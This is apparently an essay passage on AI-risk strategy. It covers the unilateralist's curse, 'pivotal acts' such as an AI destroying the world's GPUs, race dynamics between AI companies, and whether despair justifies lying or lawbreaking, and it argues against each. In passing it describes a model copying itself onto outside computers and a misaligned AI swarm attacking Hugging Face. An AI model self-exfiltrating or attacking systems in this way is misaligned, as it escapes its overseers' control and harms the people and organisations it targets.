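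A majority vote would block nearly every good step in this case, as Ellsberg's defenders would expect. Requiring three people to agree removes most of the danger and still lets most good steps through. The best number depends heavily on how often people recognise a good step and on how much worse a harmful one would be, so three won't always be right. But a person who can't persuade even two well-informed colleagues has a strong reason to wait.

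The table also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Three friends who have read the same gloomy forum post and talked about it for a month are likely to make the same mistakes, so their views are closer to one opinion than to three independent ones. A pessimist who wants to check her judgment should ask someone who has the same information but makes a different forecast.

### What hopelessness adds

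A hopeless researcher is more likely to publish than a hopeful one. She thinks the world is already lost, so publishing can't make things worse. She also expects nothing useful from anyone else and thinks there is no time to ask.

People who believe that nothing can get worse are wrong unless the chance of survival is exactly zero, because publishing, like the secret takeover, could ruin worlds that would otherwise survive. Such a step looks best to whoever thinks the fewest of those worlds exist, so the person who publishes is likely to be the most pessimistic of the twenty, and may be more pessimistic than the evidence justifies. Hopelessness therefore makes the curse worse by giving people another way to overrate the step.

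She may be right to expect nothing from others, if she means that governments and companies won't fix the problem. Well-informed people disagree about that. But even if she is right, other people's objections could still have value. The nineteen researchers who kept the method secret may have no plan for saving the world and still know as much as she does about how careless companies would use it.

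Lack of time can also be a good reason to act alone. An engineer who sees a model copying itself onto outside computers should cut the power without consulting anyone first, and she can turn it back on later. For most decisions, the deadline is much less clear. If a researcher expects a catastrophe in two years, a month of consultation takes about 4% of the time left. In the example above, requiring three people's agreement lowers the chance of a harmful publication from 64% to 7.5%, which is well worth a month's delay.

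The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that he was wrong to speak, but he couldn't undo that decision when he changed his mind about the German threat.

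### The argument for a pivotal act

The best-known proposal for acting alone in AI safety is the "pivotal act", a single decisive step by which one group with advanced AI stops everybody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives its strongest rationale, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The chips and knowledge needed to build AGI keep spreading. Two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others will be able to.
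2. If the leading group builds a safe AI and does nothing else, one of the others will eventually build an unsafe one.
3. So while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest.

The second step is hard to dispute if one accepts the first. Suppose the leading group is perfectly careful, but each of the five that follow has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse. Any of several groups can make the decision to build an AGI for everybody, and the group that most underrates the danger is likely to go ahead. A pivotal act is therefore an attempt to prevent one dangerous unilateral action by taking another.

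Yudkowsky also argues that an AI too weak to do harm would be too weak to stop other people's projects, so the group would need a powerful AI that it could trust. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He says that he doesn't advocate this, and uses it only as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

His argument gives a worker who has lost hope no reason to do anything drastic today. It concerns a group that has already built a very powerful AI and made it do what they want, which *AGI Ruin* presents as extremely unlikely. Anyone who despairs of alignment also has reason to despair of pivotal acts, since a group that attempted one with an untrustworthy AI could itself cause the catastrophe.

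### Critch's objections and the replies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could kill everyone and that some group other than the leading one would probably build an unsafe AGI if the world allowed it. But he denies that the leading group must therefore stop the others by force. He argues that before the group has AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed force was necessary, and he thought most of them hadn't considered this possibility.

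He also objects that the intention does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will tolerate that. Other organisations will stop trusting it, and new employees who question the plan will look like traitors. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, and will take more risks to get powerful AI first.

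Critch thinks AI companies are the wrong people to prepare a way of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, though he doesn't object to humanity having one. The literature on the unilateralist's curse gives another reason to agree with him. Suppose five companies each have to judge whether their own AI is safe enough for a pivotal act. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead with an unsafe AI. A vote among the five would help, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that counting only people who are able to act can skew the result, because those who thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. Here, the vote would leave out everyone who declined to build a powerful AI, along with billions of people who would have to live with the outcome.

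In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader replied that supporters were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions such as the United Nations to care, not that they were reasoning badly. The reader added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," but agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action does harm. The reply seems right about the source of the disagreement. If outsiders will never help, Critch's alternative fails, although the fear and mistrust he describes would still do harm.

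Two months later, Critch proposed replacing the single act with a "pivotal process", in which many companies and states each carry out part of the change. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) was a more secure internet with a distributed system for shutting down rogue AIs. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the plan sounded less frightening than his own example only because it was vaguer. Spreading a plan across many actors makes it easier to correct mistakes along the way, but the plan may still require someone to use force.

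Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to think about it beforehand, because a group that rushes into one at the last minute is more likely to cause a disaster. He also pointed out that refusing to act can be dangerous. American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic prevented harm from bad tests, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm. He rejected the comparison with a Hail Mary, calling a pivotal act "a very specific key" for a very specific lock.

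Another commenter thought the chance of doom was one of the main points in dispute, since it affects how attractive a high-variance act looks. This commenter favoured pivotal processes and gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger, who favoured pivotal acts, gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being how humanity is saved.

Bensinger was mostly defending discussion of pivotal acts, whereas Critch was attacking a plan to carry one out, so both can be right. People who argue about pivotal acts in public give others a chance to find the flaws, which guards against the unilateralist's curse. A company that quietly intends to carry one out denies others that chance. But a rival may not believe that a company is only discussing a pivotal act.

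### From a single act to a treaty

Critch noted in 2022 that none of the leading AI companies seemed to support pivotal acts. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* concludes from this that building a safe AI won't prevent a catastrophe if companies won't use it to stop unsafe ones, and that people should concentrate on worldwide regulation of hardware and data.

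MIRI now puts much of its public effort into a similar answer. In November, its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes that countries halt work on AI far more capable than people until they can do it safely. The team calls a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover. It also hopes to win support from people who worry instead about mass unemployment, misuse or conflict between states. In May, MIRI (2026) pointed to widespread calls for such an agreement.

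This is less of a reversal than it may appear. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the big companies would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide, and an international halt is meant to achieve that stop. MIRI now devotes more effort to persuading outsiders, as Critch had recommended. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), mentions six new governance papers and a planned debate at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence. It also links to a Fox News segment in which Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, used Anthropic's Mythos model to explain wider concerns about advanced AI. Using a new model's abilities to alarm people outside the field is close to what Critch suggested, although he had expected the companies to do it.

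One country can also spoil a treaty by refusing to join. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one party blocks a good action instead of taking a harmful one. If an agreement needs ten countries and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is about a 40% chance that at least one refuses. Governments also have selfish reasons to stay out, which the model leaves aside. Yudkowsky's question to Critch about countries that refuse therefore applies to a treaty as well. But governments can negotiate a treaty and revise it if it turns out badly, whereas a group that carries out a pivotal act gives nobody else the chance to do either.

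### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

The researchers in the examples so far have been wrong only occasionally, but some experienced AI risk workers doubt whether they can tell help from harm at all. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) quotes Karnofsky as saying his confidence that his work does more good than harm is "worse than 51/49". He thinks 60/40 is more reasonable for work of smaller scope, but that people who try to affect the whole future always overestimate how reliably their actions do good. He is still excited to work on AI safety. Jesse Clifton, who ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, stepped down in 2025 for what the post describes as similar reasons.

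The post attributes part of this to "hidden failure". A company with a bad product runs out of customers, but a safety project can make a catastrophe more likely and still have users, citations, funding and admiring friends, because these show only that people have taken up the work.

Doubt of this kind counts much more heavily against irreversible steps than against ordinary work. Suppose a step has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. On average it is worth 0.02 units. If the true chance of doing good is 49%, it is worth −0.02, and nobody could reliably tell the two cases apart. If the person taking the step can notice the harm and undo half of it, the step is worth 0.265 units at 51% and 0.235 at 49%, so she no longer needs to know which chance is correct to expect it to do more good than harm.

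Being able to stop a project does little good if the person running it doesn't notice the harm, and harm is hard to notice when failure is hidden. A researcher who starts a training programme for AI engineers could decide at the outset to count how many graduates go on to make models more capable instead of safer, and to close the programme if most do.

Someone with so little confidence should also be easy to talk out of an irreversible step. With the chances used for the twenty researchers, someone who is 51% confident that publishing is good should drop to about 43% after learning that one informed colleague thinks it is harmful. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gave similar advice more bluntly, "Don't get too clever", and expected anything questionable or complicated to do harm as often as good.

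A researcher who keeps the method secret can't be sure that secrecy helps either. But she can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when she is unsure, as long as she uses the time to find out more and the opportunity isn't about to disappear.

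## Despair about cooperation and the decision to join the race

A researcher who keeps a dangerous method secret achieves little if somebody at a rival company publishes it next month. If she feels sure that will happen, she may decide to use the method first, and carefully. Some people reason the same way about AI as a whole. They may be quite hopeful about alignment but think nobody can get companies and governments to slow down. This narrower hopelessness can lead them to work very hard on the technology they fear.

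### The argument for building it first

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other people will soon build very powerful AI, whatever careful people do.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. Careful people would build it more safely than the others.
4. By joining in, they don't hurry the others enough to cancel the benefit.
5. So careful people should build it, preferably first.

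In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a detailed case for taking part in the race, but he denies that his strategy is to rush out a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can look inside them, and whether it will hold one back when something looks wrong, so he also rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds.

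A careful company can also influence the others, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. This influence is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

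Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic made a similar point about democratic leadership in its statement on the Paris AI summit. Amodei also finds governments slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

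Only the word "infeasible" expresses despair about cooperation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who believes this has a reason to keep building AI even if every rival offers to stop.

The third premise is hard to check. Any company can join the race because it considers itself the most careful, but at most one can be right about that. According to a column that NDTV carried, each company doubts that its rivals would use powerful AI wisely.

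The fourth premise depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins the race and 10% if a careful one does. If joining gives the careful company a 30% chance of winning, it lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. But if another competitor makes everyone hurry, and that adds 4 points to both figures, joining raises the risk by 1 point overall. Amodei is counting on other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. If they do, joining could still lower the risk.

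In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to "race to the top", and so pulls others into both races. He thinks this isn't worthwhile if the "top" is far from safe enough. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can pull others upward to some extent without being in the lead. Amodei's argument therefore supports having a careful company near the front better than it supports trying to be first.

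### How the belief makes itself true

Imagine two companies that each decide whether to hold back or race. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 4 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 4. A company should therefore hold back only if it thinks q is above 40%.

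Suppose two AI companies each get 4 from racing, whatever the other does, while holding back gets a company 10 if the other also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will hold back, each expects 3 from holding back and 4 from racing, so both race and get 4. If each had put the chance at 50%, both would have held back and got 10. The companies want the same things in both cases and differ only in what they expect of each other. After racing, each company sees that its rival raced too and concludes that it was right to distrust its rival, though it has only learned what the rival does when the rival expects a race.

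In the AI race, restraint is stable once both sides expect it, so a company leader who tells everyone that slowing down is impossible helps to make it impossible. People often picture the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice even against a rival who is certain to hold back, and mutual restraint fails unless something enforces it.

The companies could escape without trusting each other more, if being wrong cost them less. Say that inspectors inside each company would report a broken promise within weeks, so that a company that had held back could start again before it lost everything. If it then gets 3 instead of 0, it should hold back when:

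10q + 3(1 − q) > 4

This is true whenever q is above about 14%. Two companies that put the chance at 30% would now both hold back.

The pessimist's argument is stronger when more companies are in the race. If there are five, and restraint is worthwhile only when all of them hold back, each company needs to be about 80% sure that each of its four rivals will do so, assuming they decide independently.

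### Jacob Coxon's accusation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he believed in its safety efforts, according to Financial Express (2026). He resigned on 8 September and left the industry, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Coxon asks why people who fear AI still build it. He says that many at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understand them but "are locked in a race to get there first". They believe, he says, that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. He thinks this argument for building it first needs "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories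 available".

He didn't share the despair he described. He was optimistic about coordination because the Hugging Face attack had made it easier to imagine American companies agreeing on a pace. He was less optimistic about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on more capable models. He also urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure they were under.

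Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the fear. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he later said he thought present models posed little risk. He worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads related work at the company, said publicly that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

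Neither of Hubinger's posts conceded that Anthropic was irresponsible or locked in a race. That claim rests on Coxon's description of his colleagues, whom he had known for less than a year, and Amodei's account of the company's purpose contradicts it. Both accounts may be accurate, since a founder can mean to set an example while many of his staff feel they have to win. But Hubinger's reply does weaken the case for trying to win the race, because a careful company that finishes first with no plan for alignment gains nothing from its lead unless it then stops.

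### Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people in AI safety had dismissed slowing down before they had thought much about it. She sketches a conversation in which some people try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and give up after fifteen years. When somebody asks whether they should try to stop dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and they aren't delusional. Grace considers this a double standard, because enormous obstacles in technical alignment had inspired enormous efforts.

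Grace also disputes the idea that the world builds whatever it can. Countries barely pursue human cloning, although they never explicitly agreed not to. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is good evidence that caution can hold back something valuable, though it also shows that caution can do harm. Her examples are less convincing as a guide to AI, because no company stood to make hundreds of billions of dollars from human cloning.

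She then questions whether AI is a race in the usual sense. In her simplest model, building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is also a chance d that everyone loses 10. With d at 50%, each player should do whatever the other does. Her payoffs imply that a player should hold back if the chance that the rival does so is greater than:

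(9 − 10d) / 10d

| Chance that building destroys everything | When to hold back |
|---|---|
| 30% | Never |
| 50% | If the rival is more than 80% likely to |
| 70% | If the rival is more than 29% likely to |
| 95% | Always |

As with pivotal acts, the more hopeless a player is about alignment, the weaker her reason to go first.

Grace chose the payoffs for illustration, with extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, even a 10% chance of it would make racing foolish against a player who holds back. But if the rival races regardless, racing is still the better choice in the model unless d is above 90%. This is partly because a second builder adds no danger in the model, whereas two companies in a hurry are probably more dangerous than one.

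Grace built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and safety work also helps the rival. In one scenario, the rival puts everything into capabilities, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival benefits from half of the other player's safety work. The other player's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing, because losing to a rival who has half the safety work is better than winning with none. Grace warns that the model is crude and sensitive to its numbers, and for the same reason she distrusts people who are sure they must race.

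She argues that even a delay of a year or two could be worthwhile, since politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. Amodei disagrees about the timing. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. So he objected to the early proposals mainly because he thought the time would be wasted, rather than because he thought nobody would cooperate.

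Grace only tentatively favoured slowing AI down, and she was describing her own part of a large community. She argued more firmly that people should investigate the option before rejecting it, and she seems right about that.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Hopes for restraint in AI development suffered two setbacks in early 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Whatever the company's reasons, any rival that had expected it to hold back now had grounds to be less confident that it would.

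By June Anthropic was raising the possibility of a pause that several companies would observe and verify together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it, since competitors can't freely agree to hold back their products. Anthropic's offer also applied only if every rival paused too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called the offer a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

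In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Financial Express later reported 1,386 signatories. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories said that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

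The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. But the letter is still directly relevant to the restraint game, because senior people at rival companies publicly told each other that they wanted the option of holding back together. That should make everyone think the others are more likely to hold back. Employees don't decide what their companies do, but several of these signatories had more say than most.

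Amodei went further in September and called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. These evaluators would serve as the inspectors in the restraint game, who reduce the harm from misplaced trust.

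Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but the only step he promised to match was the one on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. A company that does this can keep racing internally, where recursive self-improvement would happen anyway.

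Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep the country out of global decisions about it. This was predictable, because Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate. But Trump did not refuse all cooperation. The White House soon promoted steps similar to embedded evaluators in an accord with the industry, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

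### What followed after October

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. At the end of November it announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

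Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Tech Trenches points this out but still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the delay was probably real, but Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

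Anthropic's rivals had made no promise to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" and said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, Anthropic could lose its position after a few more delays of that length.

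Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own standard, the voluntary wait is far too short, and a useful one needs a law that Trump shows little sign of wanting.

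People who despaired of a binding slowdown have been right so far, but two companies have held back, which some people thought no company would ever do. OpenAI paused its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic accepted a delay that it considered costly. Neither case shows that a company would hold back for long while a rival overtook it, because OpenAI was reacting to its own accident and six weeks is a short delay compared with a year.

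The continuing race is weaker evidence that cooperation is hopeless than it looks, because companies that would all prefer a slowdown would still race if each expected the others to. Trump's refusal is stronger evidence, since he was responding to an actual proposal. But that proposal was a general call to slow down, and neither he nor China's leaders have rejected a detailed agreement with inspections on both sides.

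Anthropic could get better evidence about whether its rivals will cooperate without giving up much. It could keep its 14-day wait whatever they do, and offer to extend it to 60 days if OpenAI and Google do the same and let embedded evaluators check. Its lawyers would have to structure the offer to comply with antitrust law. If the others refused, Anthropic would have delayed each model by two weeks and would have a much better reason to think they won't cooperate.

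## Treating honesty, ethics and the law as expendable

AI companies that want to slow down together have to worry about antitrust law. To someone who expects AI to kill everybody, it can seem absurd to let a competition statute stand in the way, and she may start to feel the same about rules against lying, stealing and hurting people. Her argument would go like this:

1. A catastrophe is nearly certain.
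2. This forbidden act would make it less likely.
3. No norm matters more than that.
4. I can judge all this reliably.
5. So I should do it.

The first premise supports the argument less than it seems to. A fraud or an assault hurts its victim just as much whatever the odds of survival. But a small increase in the log odds of survival raises its probability far less when survival is unlikely, so a pessimist has less to gain by breaking a norm. Pessimism may still make the argument more tempting, but mainly because honest methods look useless too, as in the "nothing to lose" hypothesis.

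The third premise is hard to reject unless one thinks lying and killing are always wrong. Most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and some philosophers think that even the most serious prohibitions can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. Human extinction would exceed any threshold they might set. So unless an AI risk worker thinks norms are absolute, her case against the argument depends on the second and fourth premises, which concern whether the act would help and whether she is in a position to know.

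### Lying to keep people calm or to raise money

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, the imaginary questioner asks whether he should pretend that everything is fine, so that people can die with a smile. When Yudkowsky says no, the questioner argues for lying on strategic grounds. He says that calm people won't get in the way, and that his side could raise a lot of money by lying to its supporters about how much hope there is.

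The comforting lie is the more sympathetic of the two, because if death were certain and nobody could prevent it, the truth might only make people miserable. But they would still be making decisions, and a father who believes that all is well may spend his last two years working weekends for a promotion. If there is any chance of survival, calming people may remove it, because frightened voters are one of the few things that could make governments act. Yudkowsky's own answer is that if everyone is going to die anyway, he may as well speak plainly first.

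The fundraising lie has a clearer benefit. A director might tell donors that her safety method has a 30% chance of working when she thinks it has 1%, and raise $2 million. If the donors would otherwise have funded another safety group, she has moved their money from an honestly described project to one she doesn't believe in. If they would have spent it on themselves, the field has gained $2 million. But she now has to hide disappointing results from them, and probably from some of her staff, which makes it harder for anyone to tell her that the method should be dropped.

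Yudkowsky's main objection is that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with other people or with each other. As a rough illustration, suppose an official thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a researcher warns her about it. Honest researchers would give such a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% if it weren't. The table shows the probability of danger she should assign after the warning, depending on what share of researchers she thinks would give it regardless of what they believed.

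| Researchers who would warn her regardless | Her estimate after one warning |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 17% |
| All | 10% |

A few liars are enough to do serious damage, and honest researchers lose their influence too. No individual liar will notice this, because one more lie barely changes the official's opinion of the field. The same thing happens if researchers instead lie by telling her that a dangerous model is safe.

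Yudkowsky also thinks that a lie would do the most harm if an unexpected hope appeared. People would have to act on it together and quickly, and he asks why those who had been deceived "should believe anything you say". An AI risk worker can still keep secrets. A researcher who doesn't publish a dangerous method deceives nobody unless she claims that no such method exists.

### Selling ethics at the price of failure

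When his questioner keeps asking for a calculation, Yudkowsky gives the example of robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor. He says some people who hear this suggestion immediately think about getting caught, their reputation, and what would happen if everyone did it. Others count only the money the poor receive. When somebody mentions the harm, they treat it as an objection to judging acts by their consequences, although the harm is itself a consequence. Yudkowsky tells this second group to stop calculating and ask themselves informally what good behaviour is.

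That advice is condescending, but the mistake he describes is common. A calculation that favors a crime doesn't justify it if it leaves out half the downsides. The fundraising director would be making this mistake if she counted the $2 million but forgot the official.

He gives a second reason, which applies to pessimists in particular. He says there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if doing so would save the world, but there is no point in breaking them and failing anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and so he calls himself a relatively safe person to be around while the world is ending. He believes that no extreme and unethical act would work, including the next one somebody proposes. He admits that someone who had no idea what was coming would be even safer to be around.

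A commenter objected that the post too conveniently assumes nothing unethical would work. The commenter argued that people should break ethical rules if doing so improves the odds even by 1 in 100,000, because what matters is the outcome, not how hard humanity tried. If the commenter meant a 1 in 100,000 increase in the chance of survival, the arithmetic is uncomfortable, because that increase would save 80,000 lives in expectation, more than enough to outweigh one lie.

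Another reader answered that most people's judgements about such tiny improvements are wrong, and that they often expect an act to help when it will do harm. This is a better reply than saying that the gain is small. If a helpful breach and a harmful one change the odds by equal amounts, a person should act on her judgement only if she is right more than half the time. She has to be right much more often if her mistakes do more damage than her successes do good.

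| Damage from a mistake, compared with the gain from a success | How often she must be right |
|---|---|
| The same | More than 50% |
| 3 times as large | More than 75% |
| 10 times as large | More than 91% |
| 100 times as large | More than 99% |

Hardly anybody has a record showing they are right 91% of the time about how secret or illegal acts would affect the future of AI. In the same exchange, someone who proposed buying time by methods such as halting the world's semiconductor supply chains admitted to being poorly calibrated about probabilities below 1%. Anyone who can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance also can't tell a gain of 1 in 100,000 from a loss of the same size. So the commenter's principle may be correct without giving anyone a reason to act.

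This reply also casts doubt on ordinary lobbying and research, as Karnofsky's remark about his own work suggests, because if nobody can tell whether an action will help or harm, careful people can't either. But when a lawful project goes wrong, other people can see it and object. A fraud or an attack depends on nobody finding out in time, so people who might have caught the mistake don't get the chance. It is also certain to harm somebody at the start, while the benefit may never arrive.

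### If the forbidden act would work

Yudkowsky's reply in the 2022 post is incomplete, because the objection that an unethical act would fail gives someone who is convinced it would succeed no reason to refrain. This matters in practice because, among the British students who opposed higher tuition fees, those who thought aggression worked tended to support it.

Yudkowsky had given a different answer fourteen years earlier, in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argues that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, while other instincts make sure that they benefit themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If so, the feeling that a power grab would be righteous and altruistic is weak evidence that it would be. His remedy is a rule that he admits sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, nobody may cheat to seize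 power, even when it would benefit the tribe.

He words it that way deliberately. If the rule covered only acts that *seem* beneficial, everyone would reply that theirs really was.

The rule is less paradoxical than it sounds if breaking norms rarely helps. If one in a hundred of the norm-breaking plans people think up would help, and a careful person approves 90% of the good plans and only 5% of the bad ones, then only about 15% of the plans she approves are good. She should reject all of them, including the good ones, unless a good plan does at least five and a half times as much good as a bad one does harm. But if half of such plans would help, about 95% of those she approves would be good, and the rule would be a bad one. Yudkowsky thinks history supports the prohibitions but gives no figures, so this part of his case depends on the reader's own sense of how such plans usually end.

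Philosophers often test rules like this by assuming away uncertainty. In their best-known example, a person can save five people from a train only by pushing one into its path, and knows for certain that it will work. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be that certain, but he calls his own reply a dodge. He thinks it is fair to make people face hard cases, since every legal system involves an implicit decision about how many innocent people to jail in order to catch the guilty. He concludes that the rule is right for humans because they are so unreliable, but that it isn't an ultimate truth, and a well-designed AI might correctly push the one person.

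So the norm still applies to any act that only *seems* likely to work, however strong the feeling, and every real decision is about such an act. According to a commenter, when people asked him in April 2026 whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he denied having said so and linked to this essay. Some other people in AI safety preferred to say that trying to murder someone is evil for the usual reasons. Their answer has the advantage that a cleverer plan can't justify an exception. It also takes account of the victim, whose claim not to be attacked doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

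The norm against breaking the law is harder to defend when an illegal act is urgent and fairly obviously useful. For example, a night guard might smash a locked door to cut the power to a model that is copying itself onto outside computers. Many legal systems would excuse him, because the danger was immediate, he had no lawful way to stop it in time, and cutting the power was likely to work. Excusing him doesn't weaken the norm, because the exception has limits that a court can check. Someone who attacks a company because it may build something lethal in three years meets none of those conditions.

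Some lawbreaking, unlike fraud or assault, is done openly and hurts nobody. For example, a protester might sit in a company's doorway, give the police her name and pay the fine. She may be wrong about whether sit-ins help, but other people can see what she did, argue with her and persuade her to stop.

### A warning about desperate readers

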